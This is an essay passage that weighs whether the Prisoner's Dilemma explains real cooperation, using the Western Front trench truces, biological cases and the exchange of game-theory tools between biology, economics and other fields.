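Northcott and Alexandrova want causal explanations because policymakers need to know what would happen if they changed something. They draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that explaining an outcome by a cause means claiming that changing the cause would change the outcome. Suppose two petrol stations are in a price war. A researcher who explains it as a Prisoner's Dilemma claims that each station cuts its prices because it gains by doing so, whatever the other charges. If the researcher is right, the price war should end if drivers stop switching to the cheaper station.

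A model can meet this standard even if some of its assumptions are false, as long as the errors do not affect the outcome. Northcott and Alexandrova doubt that the game usually qualifies, because people's choices depend heavily on circumstances that the payoff table omits. In the Wall Street Game experiment, for example, the name of the game strongly affected people's choices.

Others say the game explains by *unification*, since one payoff table can describe arms races, strikes and viruses. The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that a theory that explains in this way must cover many kinds of case (range) and also rule some things out (stringency), since a theory compatible with everything covers many cases too easily. Northcott and Alexandrova object that economists define utility so broadly that almost any behaviour could count as maximising it. A prisoner could be maximising utility by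 confessing, because he wanted to go free, or by staying silent, because he wanted to be loyal.

This objection applies to researchers who choose the payoffs after seeing the behaviour. If they measure the payoffs independently of the behaviour, the one-shot game does rule out cooperation by rational players. The repeated game rules out much less, because by the folk theorem patient players with the same payoffs may cooperate always, sometimes or never.

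Northcott and Alexandrova also consider mathematical explanations, such as the one statistical mechanics gives for why heat flows from hot air to cold. They argue that such an explanation of a real event still needs evidence that the mathematics fits the event.

### The story that comes with the table

The historian of economics Mary Morgan argues that a Prisoner's Dilemma has three essential parts: the table, the order of the payoffs and a story. The story gives the players reasons for what they do. Researchers also compare it with a real situation to decide whether the two are of the same type.

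The Prisoner's Dilemma also fits stories other than that of the two prisoners. In Puccini's opera *Tosca*, the police chief Scarpia promises Tosca a fake execution for her lover if she gives herself to him. He secretly orders a real one, and she stabs him. Both would have preferred the bargain to what happened, but each gained by cheating, whatever the other did. Although the payoff table is the same, preventing the outcome would require different actions in a police station and in Scarpia's study.

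Binmore, by contrast, thinks that such stories mainly help readers remember who gets which payoff. Northcott and Alexandrova side with Morgan. Alexandrova had argued earlier that an economic model is only a template for a causal claim, which researchers must complete with knowledge from outside the model. On this view, two researchers can agree about the game's mathematics and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because they disagree about the story.

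### Truces in the trenches

On parts of the Western Front, opposing soldiers limited their attacks on each other for weeks or months, although their commanders tried to stop them. Some of these truces covered only mealtimes or certain places. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth described this "live and let live" system in his 1980 book *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, based on diaries, letters and interviews, with material from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. According to a summary by the book's publisher, Pan Macmillan, soldiers spent 90 per cent of their time in combat on small-scale fighting, in which they often had some choice about what to do.

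In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod used Ashworth's evidence to explain how the truces began, what sustained them, why they broke down and why few other wars had them. He treated battalions of about a thousand men as players who could either shoot to kill or deliberately miss. Axelrod reasoned that shooting to kill was better in the short run whatever the enemy did, because weakening the enemy made a battalion more likely to survive if a major battle followed. This makes T larger than R and P larger than S. Both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, so R is larger than P. Because the same units faced each other for long periods, the game was repeated and they could cooperate by reciprocating.

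Much of the evidence fits. Soldiers retaliated when the other side broke a truce, but usually within limits. They also showed that they could do more damage if they wanted to. German snipers, for example, fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. When a battalion left the front line, its men explained the local understandings to their replacements.

Axelrod's most striking evidence is how the truces ended. Soldiers could deceive their commanders about ordinary patrols, and one unit kept a coil of German wire to send a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol. Commanders then began to order raids on enemy trenches, which soldiers could not fake because a raid produced either prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked another, and the truces collapsed.

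Northcott and Alexandrova compare this account with Ashworth's and find gaps in Axelrod's answers to all four questions, though their criticism of the last is only implicit:

| Question | Axelrod's answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How did truces begin? | Both sides paused for meals or bad weather, and each saw that the other might reciprocate | This comes from the history, since the game itself does not predict where or when a truce will start |
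| What sustained them? | Repeated contact and the threat of retaliation | Rituals, moral feelings and ways to stop retaliation from escalating |
| Why did they break down? | Raids | Tunnelling under enemy trenches, and conflicts between front-line and other troops |
| Why in this war? | The same units faced each other in fixed positions | Truces existed only about a quarter of the time, although trench warfare was static |

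Axelrod himself acknowledged some of the problems. The soldiers often retaliated two or three times for each attack, whereas tit for tat retaliates once. They also came to care about the men opposite. After a German salvo interrupted one truce, a Saxon soldier climbed onto the parapet to apologise and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod suggested that cooperation had changed the soldiers' payoffs. If so, they may no longer have been playing the game he started with.

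The gap in the last row of the table is the most serious. The repeated game is compatible with both truces and constant fighting, so it cannot explain why one part of the front was quiet and another was not unless a researcher adds the kind of information that Ashworth collected. Ashworth explains the variation mainly by the different attitudes and incentives of elite and non-elite units. Truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units.

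The artillery on each side was also a separate player. The infantry had trouble hitting the enemy's guns, so they asked their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press the enemy gunners to stop firing. This reduced shelling more than attacking the guns directly did, but a game between two battalions leaves it out.

Other objections apply more to tit for tat than to the repeated game. The sociologist Seiyama (2018) points out in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?* that if both sides had used tit for tat, neither would have attacked first, and a single attack would have set off endless retaliation. But attacks were common, and retaliation died down. He finds that when mistakes occur and the players are patient enough, more tolerant or contrite versions of tit for tat earn more. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own mistake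 without striking back, which fits the Saxon's apology. Seiyama also thinks both sides used their moves to send messages. His analysis answers Northcott and Alexandrova's complaint that nobody had tried to improve on Axelrod's model of the truces, but it does not explain why most of the front had no truces.

### Did the soldiers gain by shooting?

Some critics deny that the soldiers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician and political scientist Gelman (2008) argues that they held their fire because this immediately reduced their own risk. A soldier who shoots reveals his position and may draw return fire. Gelman said in a 2005 talk, *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science*, that shooting was risky whether or not the other side was shooting. On his account, the commanders had to change the soldiers' incentives to make them fight. Gelman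 notes on the political science site Good Authority that he used the same history as Axelrod, so they disagree about how to interpret it.

The disagreement is over whether a unit gains more from shooting than it risks. Suppose a unit gains 2 from weakening the enemy, loses 1 from the risk it takes by shooting, and loses 3 from enemy fire. Shooting then brings the unit a net gain of 1 and the enemy a loss of 3. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where holding fire counts as helping. If the loss from the risk is 3 instead of 1, a unit that shoots loses 1 overall, whatever the enemy does. Holding fire is then the better choice even if the two sides never meet again, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of reciprocity.

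*Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), Joanne Gowa's review of Axelrod's book, quotes Ashworth's remark that "aggression and survival were inversely related". But Ashworth was writing about the total amount of fire between the trenches, so the remark mainly shows that mutual restraint was better than mutual killing, as Axelrod had assumed. It does not show whether one side could gain by shooting while the other held its fire.

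Axelrod quotes a soldier whose account better supports Gelman. The soldier thought some sectors were quiet because neither side meant to advance there. If so, weakening the enemy had little value in the places where truces were common. A battalion and its soldiers may also have had different incentives. The battalion might benefit if a hundred men sniped, but each sniper took a personal risk for a benefit he shared with about a thousand others.

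Gelman's argument is weaker for gunners, who were much safer from return fire. One soldier said it would have been "child's play" to shell the crowded supply road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then have shelled the British one. He was describing a benefit that each side gave up because it feared retaliation.

Commanders could turn the payoffs back into a Prisoner's Dilemma by penalizing units that held their fire. In the example where shooting leaves a unit 1 worse off overall, a penalty of 2 for holding fire would leave a unit 1 better off if it shot. Soldiers could escape this dilemma by firing at regular times and deliberately missing. In one place, German soldiers crawled out each evening to watch the British shell burst at seven o'clock. Raids made this impossible, so they would have ended the truces on both Gelman's account and Axelrod's. The collapse of the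 truces therefore does not show which account is right.

### Stag hunts and other possible games

Other critics think researchers often choose the wrong game. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argued in 2009 that his colleagues' attention to the Prisoner's Dilemma had led them to neglect coordination problems, including the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, people want to cooperate if others will, so a law may help just by showing everyone what to expect, even if the state seldom punishes anyone.

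The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can itself be a stag hunt. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9, for example, a player choosing between tit for tat and constant defection does best to match the partner's choice. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to trust each other enough to begin. In the trenches, the choice of how to behave for a whole winter could thus have been a stag hunt even if each single day was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

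To tell the games apart, a researcher has to find out what each side would do if it were certain of the other's move and expected no later consequences:

| Game | If the other side is certain to hold its fire | If the other side is certain to shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Shoot | Shoot |
| Stag hunt | Hold fire | Shoot |
| Gelman's account | Hold fire | Hold fire |

Retaliation alone does not settle the matter, because a unit might shoot back either for an immediate gain or to deter the next attack. Units that knew they were leaving a quiet sector for good would provide better evidence. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such a unit would have a reason to attack on its last day. This test is also imperfect, since soldiers might hold their fire to protect their replacements. Laboratory researchers can run a cleaner test by letting people respond to a partner's choice in a round they know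 is the last. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, few people returned a partner's cooperation in that situation, so most of those players seemed to prefer exploiting a cooperator.

How people respond to reassurance can also help show which game they are in. In his memoir *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) retells a story from an infantry officer who served in Iraq. When his soldiers approached a village that might be hostile, the officer had them put their rifles behind their necks to show that they would not shoot first. He said that this worked, and saw it as applying the advice never to be the first to defect. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the villagers would have gained by attacking soldiers who had put their rifles out of reach. If the gesture prevented a fight, the two sides were probably in something closer to a stag hunt, in which each would have fought only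 out of fear of the other.

Some conflicts leave less room for cooperation than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Gowa's review mentions arms races in which both governments prefer mutual arming to mutual restraint, a game called *Deadlock*. A treaty to limit weapons would fail in such a race even if each side were sure that the other would keep it. An observer who saw only the growing arsenals could not tell this game from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an enforceable treaty would help.

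### The game as a baseline

Defenders of the game can answer that it shows what needs explaining. Axelrod assumed self-interest because he wanted to study the difficult case, in which concern for others does not fully account for cooperation. If selfish players can cooperate, cooperation does not always require friendship or central authority. This claim is about what is possible, so it can be true even if no soldier ever played tit for tat.

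The reply to this defence is that a baseline can lead researchers to the wrong puzzle. *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts Gelman's account and concludes that the soldiers' fighting needs more explanation than their restraint. Researchers who start from the Prisoner's Dilemma tend to assume that defection is normal.

The baseline is most useful in Olson's work on collective action, because a worker who pays no union dues can still receive the pay rise. By contrast, nobody has established that a soldier in the trenches could gain by shooting.

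### The game as a guide to research

Northcott and Alexandrova accept that the game has shaped research agendas and sometimes helped. It clarified how individual and collective interests can diverge, and it inspired a better account of relations between entrepreneurs and their investors. But they think researchers claim such benefits too easily. The soldiers already understood reciprocity, so the game did not reveal it to Ashworth or his readers. Northcott and Alexandrova think the game also drew attention away from rituals, how soldiers contained breaches, and the parts of the front without truces.

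One soldier wrote a short story about the problem of raids. In it, British commanders want a prisoner or a corpse, so their troops send a man across to the Germans with a stray dog and some money, hoping to buy a volunteer. The Germans refuse, but offer the body of a man who has just died if the British will cancel the raid and bury him decently. The commanders get their corpse and the truce continues. The soldier understood, decades before Axelrod made the same point, that a truce could survive raids only if the two sides found something to exchange.

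Axelrod writes in his memoir that he meant the trenches only as an illustration and did not expect the example to convince people, since he had picked it from a huge number of historical events. Many readers still took it as strong evidence. An example chosen because it fits a theory cannot show how often the theory is right.

He also describes research by the political scientist Paul Huth, who studied 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate military threat. Defenders who matched the other side's military preparations were more likely to succeed than those who did less or more, and Huth estimated that matching increased the probability of success by 33 per cent. This is evidence that reciprocity works in such crises, but it does not show that the countries were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because matching could also succeed in a stag hunt or a game of Chicken.

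Northcott and Alexandrova admit that a single failure proves little, and they have not surveyed the whole literature. But they argue that the trenches are a fair test, since textbooks still use the case as a leading example and few others are as detailed. Specialists in international relations now mostly use bargaining models, which they can build for a particular negotiation. In *How Models Fail*, the philosopher Arnold (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about simulations of the repeated game, finding practically no successful applications to real cases in more than 30 years. Ostrom's studies of pastures and canals are detailed enough to be an exception, but she explains the villagers' cooperation by conversation, monitoring and rule-making, which the standard game leaves out.

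### Experiments and revealed preference

Thousands of experiments have used the game, and a defender could count them as empirical successes. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that most of them vary things outside the payoff table, such as friendship, personality or the labels on the choices. Such experiments show what researchers must add to the game before it predicts behaviour. Laboratory results may also not hold for firms or soldiers, who face many other influences.

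The experiments on repeated games that Dal Bó and Fréchette combined are stronger evidence than this reply suggests. When experimenters raised the continuation probability, experienced players cooperated much more, as the theory predicts. Changing a supposed cause changed the outcome, so the results meet Woodward's standard, at least for the people in the laboratory. They are still hard to apply elsewhere, because outside the laboratory no experimenter sets the continuation probability at a known value such as 0.9. A historian can only guess how likely a British battalion thought it was to meet the same Germans next month.

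A defender of the game can avoid claims about fear or trust by reading payoffs as revealed preferences. Northcott and Alexandrova concede that the resulting explanations have content, even if they sound true by definition. For instance, explaining a truce this way still implies that the soldiers would not have cooperated if they had met only once. But Northcott and Alexandrova object that such an explanation would leave out what the soldiers felt and believed, which is most of what makes Ashworth's account informative. The explanation would also have to describe the soldiers' behaviour correctly, which Axelrod's model does not do for the trenches.

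The same problem affects using the game to give advice. Two battalions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may be wise to cooperate even if they don't, but an adviser has to know that their payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Does the thesis hold for biology?

Northcott and Alexandrova support their claim about biology mainly by quoting biologists. In 1995 Clements and Stephens wrote that there was no evidence that unrelated animals cooperate in any situation, natural or artificial, known to have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2002 Johnson and colleagues described examples in nature as "virtually non-existent" and accepted only one, Turner and Chao's viruses. They doubted several well-known cases, including fish that inspect predators, animals that remove each other's parasites and lions that defend a territory together.

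The 1995 statement was already out of date when Northcott and Alexandrova quoted it. In later experiments, some blue jays and rats did cooperate when researchers set the rewards to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the researchers also arranged the conditions that made cooperation possible, so these results do not show that wild animals face such payoffs. The thesis is about as strong for reciprocity in nature as it is for the social sciences.

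The case against the game as an explanation is much weaker for microbes. When Turner and Chao grew viruses in crowded conditions, selfish types evolved, and the measured payoffs explain how those types could spread while making the population less fit. This is the kind of causal explanation Northcott and Alexandrova ask for, although it concerns laboratory populations and explains the loss of cooperation, not its survival.

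Measurements can also show that the game does not apply, as they did for Gore and colleagues' yeast. But biologists still have to decide which effects on growth to count as part of the game, as Tarnita and Traulsen's criticism shows.

A biologist might also point to the success of Hamilton's rule, which follows from the donation game when cooperators tend to meet each other. For example, the rule helps explain why, when bee and wasp colonies lose their queen, a smaller share of workers lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related. The donation game supplies the cost and benefit in this explanation, but the difference between species comes from relatedness, which is not in the payoff table.

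## Whether a shared game has made a shared science

Even a game that explains few real cases could help researchers in different fields learn from one another. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange*, traces two transfers between fields. Biologists adopted game theory in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and roughly twenty years later economists adopted what the biologists had made of it. He compares the transfers in four respects:

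| | Economics to biology | Biology to economics |
|---|---|---|
| People | The most influential borrowers knew the least about game theory | Borrowers knew the biological literature well |
| Formal tools | Little more than strategies and the payoff table | Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation |
| Assumptions about the world | Biologists replaced them | Economists kept many of them, often reluctantly |
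| Style of work | Studies of particular species | Imaginary examples and general proofs |

In both cases, researchers looked for tools in the other field on their own, and people from the two fields rarely worked together. The best-known exception is the 1981 paper by Axelrod and Hamilton. The biologist Richard Dawkins had put them in touch.

### What biologists borrowed

The first biologists to propose using game theory knew it well. R. A. Fisher had worked on randomised strategies in 1934, ten years before the book that founded the subject, and in 1958 he suggested treating whole species as players. Richard Lewontin, who had studied the standard texts closely, worked out a similar idea in 1961. Few biologists took up either proposal, perhaps because contests between populations looked like group selection, which was losing favour.

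John Maynard Smith had far more influence and took much less interest in the details. He became interested in game theory while refereeing a manuscript by George Price, then went to Chicago to learn about it. In 1972 he still wrote that the theory was most successful for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, although game theorists had long since moved beyond them. He wanted a few basic ideas from the theory, "mainly the concept of payoff-matrix".

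Every evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is also a Nash equilibrium, but biologists reached the idea independently. Grüne-Yanoff found no evidence that Hamilton, Price or Maynard Smith had read Nash. Trivers cited the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1971 without mentioning the standard solution, but he reported Hamilton's suggestion to give each player a fixed strategy and treat the payoffs as fitness. A rare non-altruist may then be unable to spread among altruists, but rare altruists cannot spread among non-altruists either. Tit for tat also cannot spread when it is rare among defectors.

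Some of these ideas were older than game theory. In 1930 Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation of 50 males and 100 females produces 300 offspring. Each male then averages six offspring and each female three, so parents who had sons end up with more grandchildren. Selection favours sons until the numbers are equal. Hamilton later found that game theory made Fisher's argument clearer and showed its limits.

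Biologists also kept their own way of working from real species, while economists who specialised in pure theory mostly discussed invented cases, such as the two prisoners. Hamilton drew on a list of 22 species for his work on sex ratios. Maynard Smith admitted that the Siamese fighting fish was a counterexample to the restrained fighting he wanted to explain. Trivers listed the conditions his account of cleaner fish required, including that finding a new cleaner is difficult or dangerous and that cleaners live long enough for a host to use them repeatedly.

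### What economists took back

Economists turned to biology because they were dissatisfied with their own theory. By the late 1980s they had worked out how much players must know about each other's reasoning to reach a Nash equilibrium, and the requirements seemed implausible. In 1986 the mathematician Immanuel Bomze published proofs linking biologists' ideas of stability to Nash equilibrium. Economists could now keep the equilibrium and say that people reach it through some process of selection rather than by reasoning. As Binmore put it, "insects can hardly be said to think at all", yet game theory could sometimes predict what they do.

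Economists also hoped to use evolution to predict which equilibrium would arise when a game has several, but this worked less well. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both evolutionarily stable, while in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma no strategy is stable against every alternative. In 1997 the economist Larry Samuelson warned that his colleagues "must do more than simply borrow techniques from biologists".

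Robert Sugden was an early exception. In a 1986 book he used the evolutionarily stable strategy to explain how conventions about property and reciprocity can arise without anyone planning them, but he said he was not writing about genes. The people in his models start with guesses about what others will do and learn from experience. Many later economists wrote of "social selection" or of memes, ideas that supposedly spread from mind to mind as genes spread through a population, without studying how people actually acquire strategies. Grüne-Yanoff thinks they should have adapted the borrowed tools to their own subject, as biologists did with game theory.

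### Sociologists and physicists

According to Grüne-Yanoff, sociologists took game theory directly from economists and did not develop their own solution concepts. They could still use it to ask new questions. Raub and Weesie, for example, used the economists' reasoning about repeated games to study how quickly news of a cheat travels through a network.

Economists and sociologists also want different things from such models. *Introduction* (2014), which opens a journal's special section on the exchange of models between fields, summarises a comparison of their work on networks by Jaakko Kuorikoski and Caterina Marchionni. Economists try to derive as many phenomena as possible from a few assumptions about behaviour. Sociologists use a model to connect evidence about different levels of society, and accept that the next problem may need a different one.

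The same essay classifies exchanges between fields by who uses whose tools on whose problem. Biologists applied another field's tool to their own problem, while the physicists who followed Nowak and May applied their own methods for studying phase transitions to a problem from biology. Kertész and colleagues recall that until the late 1990s most physicists rejected the idea of studying human behaviour with the methods of physics. They still find collaboration with social scientists difficult, because social scientists often begin with a theory and a hypothesis, while physicists generally begin with data and a model.

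### Computational templates

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls what moves between fields in such cases a *computational template*. This is an equation or other formal structure that researchers can calculate with and that isn't tied to any one subject. It becomes a model only when someone decides what its symbols stand for and uses it for some purpose.

The donation game gives a simple example. In a well-mixed population, the replicator equation makes the ratio of cooperators to defectors, y, shrink at the constant rate c:

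rate of change of y = −c y

Physicists use this equation for radioactive decay, where y is the amount of material left and c is the decay rate. If c is 1, y halves every 0.69 time units, whether y stands for uranium or cooperators. The same solution applies to both subjects, even though radioactive decay involves no social dilemma.

It is doubtful whether the payoff table counts as a template, because researchers cannot predict anything from the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 until they add a rule, such as "choose the best reply" or "grow in proportion to success". Grüne-Yanoff therefore says that biologists imported at most a rudimentary template. The replicator equation, which economists later took from biology, is a complete one.

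Some philosophers conclude from the mathematics that biologists don't need the concept of a game. *The Concept of “Game” and Its Theoretical Roles in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2025) reports one such argument, by Chuang Liu. The replicator equation is mathematically equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists already use. Liu infers that the concept has no place in biological explanations, although social scientists need it.

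The equivalence shows that biologists can make the same calculations without the word "game", but they still need the payoffs. Turner and Chao would have had to measure the same four growth rates in their viruses whatever they called those rates. The wording matters more for the expectations it creates, which is why Tarnita and Traulsen would avoid the name "cooperator".

### Did the fields integrate?

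Many writers on interdisciplinary research treat integration as the mark of success. Grüne-Yanoff (2016) offered evolutionary game theory as a counterexample, arguing that biologists and economists had benefited from the exchange but kept separate concepts and methods. Veit replies in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Interdisciplinary Integration* (2023) that evolutionary game theory is a real case of integration.

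The two philosophers define integration in much the same way. Fields integrate when they come to overlap more in their concepts, explanations, terms, methods or data, and more overlap in any one of these is enough. The philosophers disagree about how to look for integration.

Grüne-Yanoff looks at what researchers mean by the equations they share. He rejects a common equation as evidence of a common concept because of the "idealisation gap" between reproduction and learning.

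Veit compares each field with its own past. Biologists were once openly hostile to mathematical models and now use them routinely, while economists have given up some of their strongest assumptions about rationality and run many more experiments. He points to a new field, evolutionary dynamics, whose researchers study genetic and cultural change as two cases of one process. He does not think it matters that genes and culture are copied differently, because natural selection explained a great deal even when Darwin had no correct theory of inheritance.

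Darwin did know, however, that offspring resemble their parents. An economist who applies the same theory to people needs comparable evidence that successful strategies spread. The network experiments cast doubt on whether they do, since many players ignored their neighbours' earnings. Some of Veit's other evidence has little to do with biology. He himself notes that experimental economists imported models and data from psychology and neuroscience.

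Veit concedes that the integration may be "relatively minimal". That brings him fairly close to Grüne-Yanoff, since both accept that a productive exchange took place and that large differences remain. They also agree that integration is not always desirable. In the debate over group selection, for example, biologists caused much confusion by using the same terms in different senses, and keeping the senses apart would have helped.

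### Who writes with whom

Publication records provide a different kind of evidence. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, analysed 7,758 papers from 1980 to 2021 by 12,309 authors. They assigned each author to the research area of the journals in which that person published most. The eight largest areas were these:

| Research area | Share of authors |
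|---|---|
| Computer science | 14.6% |
| Engineering | 9.8% |
| Physics | 9.8% |
| Economics and business | 8.0% |
| Ecology and environmental science | 7.5% |
| General science | 7.0% |
| Mathematics | 6.5% |
| Computational and mathematical biology | 6.0% |

Biologists founded the field but are now a minority in it, and sociology is not among its eight largest areas. Researchers from different areas often write together, but physicists and economists tend to work separately, and much of the work in computer science and engineering has only weak links to biology.

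These figures cover evolutionary game theory as a whole, not only the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Cooperation" was the most common keyword, but only about a fifth of the papers had it. The search also missed most research that does not use evolutionary models, including many experiments by economists and psychologists. Each paper's research area comes from its journal, so a biologist who publishes mainly in physics journals counts as a physicist.

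The papers do cite some of the same works, most often Maynard Smith's 1982 book, followed by Nowak and May's 1992 paper on spatial games. Five of the ten most cited works deal with lattices or networks, and none is by an economist or a sociologist. About three-quarters of the authors had only one paper in the database. People who work in a field so briefly have little time to learn what others have found.

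In *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (2019), Nikoleta Glynatsi and Vincent Knight grouped papers on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by the words they share. For the years up to 1980, one group's typical words include "shock", "money", "competitive" and "pair", while another's include "player", "conflict", "theory" and "decision". The first list sounds like experimental psychology and the second like the theory of conflict, so the literature may already have been divided before Axelrod's tournaments.

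A similar division appears in research on charities and voluntary work, a neighbouring subject. *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026) maps citations in that research and places experiments on group cooperation in one cluster and biological work on the evolution of cooperation and altruism in another. The clusters show where researchers concentrate their citations, though work in one can still cite work in the other. Reviews do little to connect the two groups. In *Social dilemma for 30 years*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) found that earlier reviews of social dilemmas often kept to the perspective of a single field, such as psychology, economics or statistical physics.

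### Old results under new names

Traulsen and Glynatsi write that researchers in different fields rediscover the same insights "under different labels with different heroes". In economics, for example, Nash's 1950 dissertation suggested that an equilibrium could describe a whole population, much as evolutionary game theorists later proposed, but this part remained unpublished for decades. In 1993 the economist Jörgen Weibull presented the passage to about a hundred people near Vienna, many of them game theorists, and nobody knew that Nash had written it.

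Different names can also hide the fact that two games are the same. In Maynard Smith's Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for something worth V. Two Doves share it and get V/2 each. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, who gets nothing. Two Hawks fight at a cost C and get (V − C)/2 each on average. If "Dove" means cooperating and "Hawk" means defecting, the payoffs are as follows:

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
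|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 2, C = 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Snowdrift game |
| V = 4, C = 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The Hawk-Dove game, the standard example of biological game theory, becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the prize is worth more than the injury. A researcher who searched only for "cooperation" could easily miss this game. Gao and colleagues had to search for both "social dilemma" and "collective action problem" to find papers about the same conflict between individual and common interests.

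In other cases, researchers study closely related questions without using each other's work. Computer scientists measure the *price of anarchy*, usually as the ratio of what a group would earn under the best common plan to what it earns when each member pursues their own interest. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators earn 6 together and two defectors earn 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. Biologists seldom calculate such a ratio, because natural selection does not work toward the best result for the group. They ask instead whether cooperation can evolve and persist.

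A biologist could use the computer scientists' measure, though. Turner and Chao's viruses would have an average fitness of about 1.13 with the best mixture of types, but 0.83 once the defectors take over, so their price of anarchy is about 1.36. An economist would have to be more careful, because adding 1 to every payoff in the first example lowers the ratio from 3 to 2 without changing the players' preferences. The ratio therefore makes sense for offspring, money or travel time, but not for utilities.

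Working apart can also leave gaps in the models. Theorists modelling punishment often choose by hand which strategies to include. Traulsen and Glynatsi point out that if theorists leave out players who punish cooperators, they cannot explain why such punishment is rare in some places. The experiments in Athens, Muscat and Riyadh showed that this punishment can be common.

But newcomers sometimes see what specialists have missed. Press and Dyson were outsiders to evolutionary game theory when they discovered zero-determinant strategies, more than thirty years after Axelrod's tournaments.

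### Attempts at a common vocabulary

The mathematics itself may be a remedy. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, argues that formal models give researchers a precise common language, which is especially useful when fields have different terms for the same structure. For example, anyone who writes out the four payoffs of the Hawk–Dove game can see when it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the mathematics does not help when researchers use one symbol for different things, such as b, which is the benefit in some papers and the temptation in others.

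Traulsen and Glynatsi propose, more modestly, that researchers define their terms in every paper instead of relying on readers to know the literature. They mention usages that a reader from another field may misunderstand: biologists write about "alleles", physicists compare a formula to the energy of "an Ising-type model", and computer scientists call their simulations "numerical experiments".

*The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) describes the most ambitious attempt so far, a database of experiments. Specialists read 1,809 articles, theses and other documents published between 1958 and 2017 in English, Chinese or Japanese. These documents report 2,636 studies with 356,283 participants in 78 societies. The specialists coded each study using the same 312 variables so that a computer can compare the results.

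The vocabulary is a hierarchy of possible influences on cooperation. Its broadest groups include the participants' characteristics, the structure of the game, the setting in which people decide, and the rules they face. Each group divides into narrower terms. For an experiment with punishment, for example, the specialists recorded who did the punishing, how much a punisher's spending took away from the target, and what rule determined the penalty. To check the coding, they coded a tenth of the articles again and dropped variables on which the coders agreed too little.

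Within the database, a user can select experiments and combine their results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Such a project could previously take years. A user could ask, for example, whether rewards work better in small groups, or in countries with a stronger rule of law. The database can also help researchers judge whether studies with disappointing results are missing from the record, and estimate how many participants a new experiment needs.

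The database makes it much easier to compare experiments by psychologists, economists and sociologists, who might otherwise read only their own journals. The sample is uneven, though, with 41 per cent of the studies from the United States. The database also does not assess how much weaknesses in individual studies' design might bias the results.

Spadaro and colleagues left out large parts of the research on cooperation. They included only studies of people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game or a resource dilemma, in which players draw on a common stock that partly regrows. That excludes stag hunts and snowdrift games, physicists' simulations, all work on animals and microbes, and field studies such as Ostrom's.

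Simulations would be fairly easy to add to the database, because physicists also report what share of players cooperate under given conditions. Biology would be harder, because every study in the database measures cooperation by what people chose in a game, and a biologist who wanted to add the worker bee would need to record relatedness and lifetime reproduction instead. Spadaro and colleagues acknowledge that a coded vocabulary can connect disciplines only if several of them adopt a similar approach.
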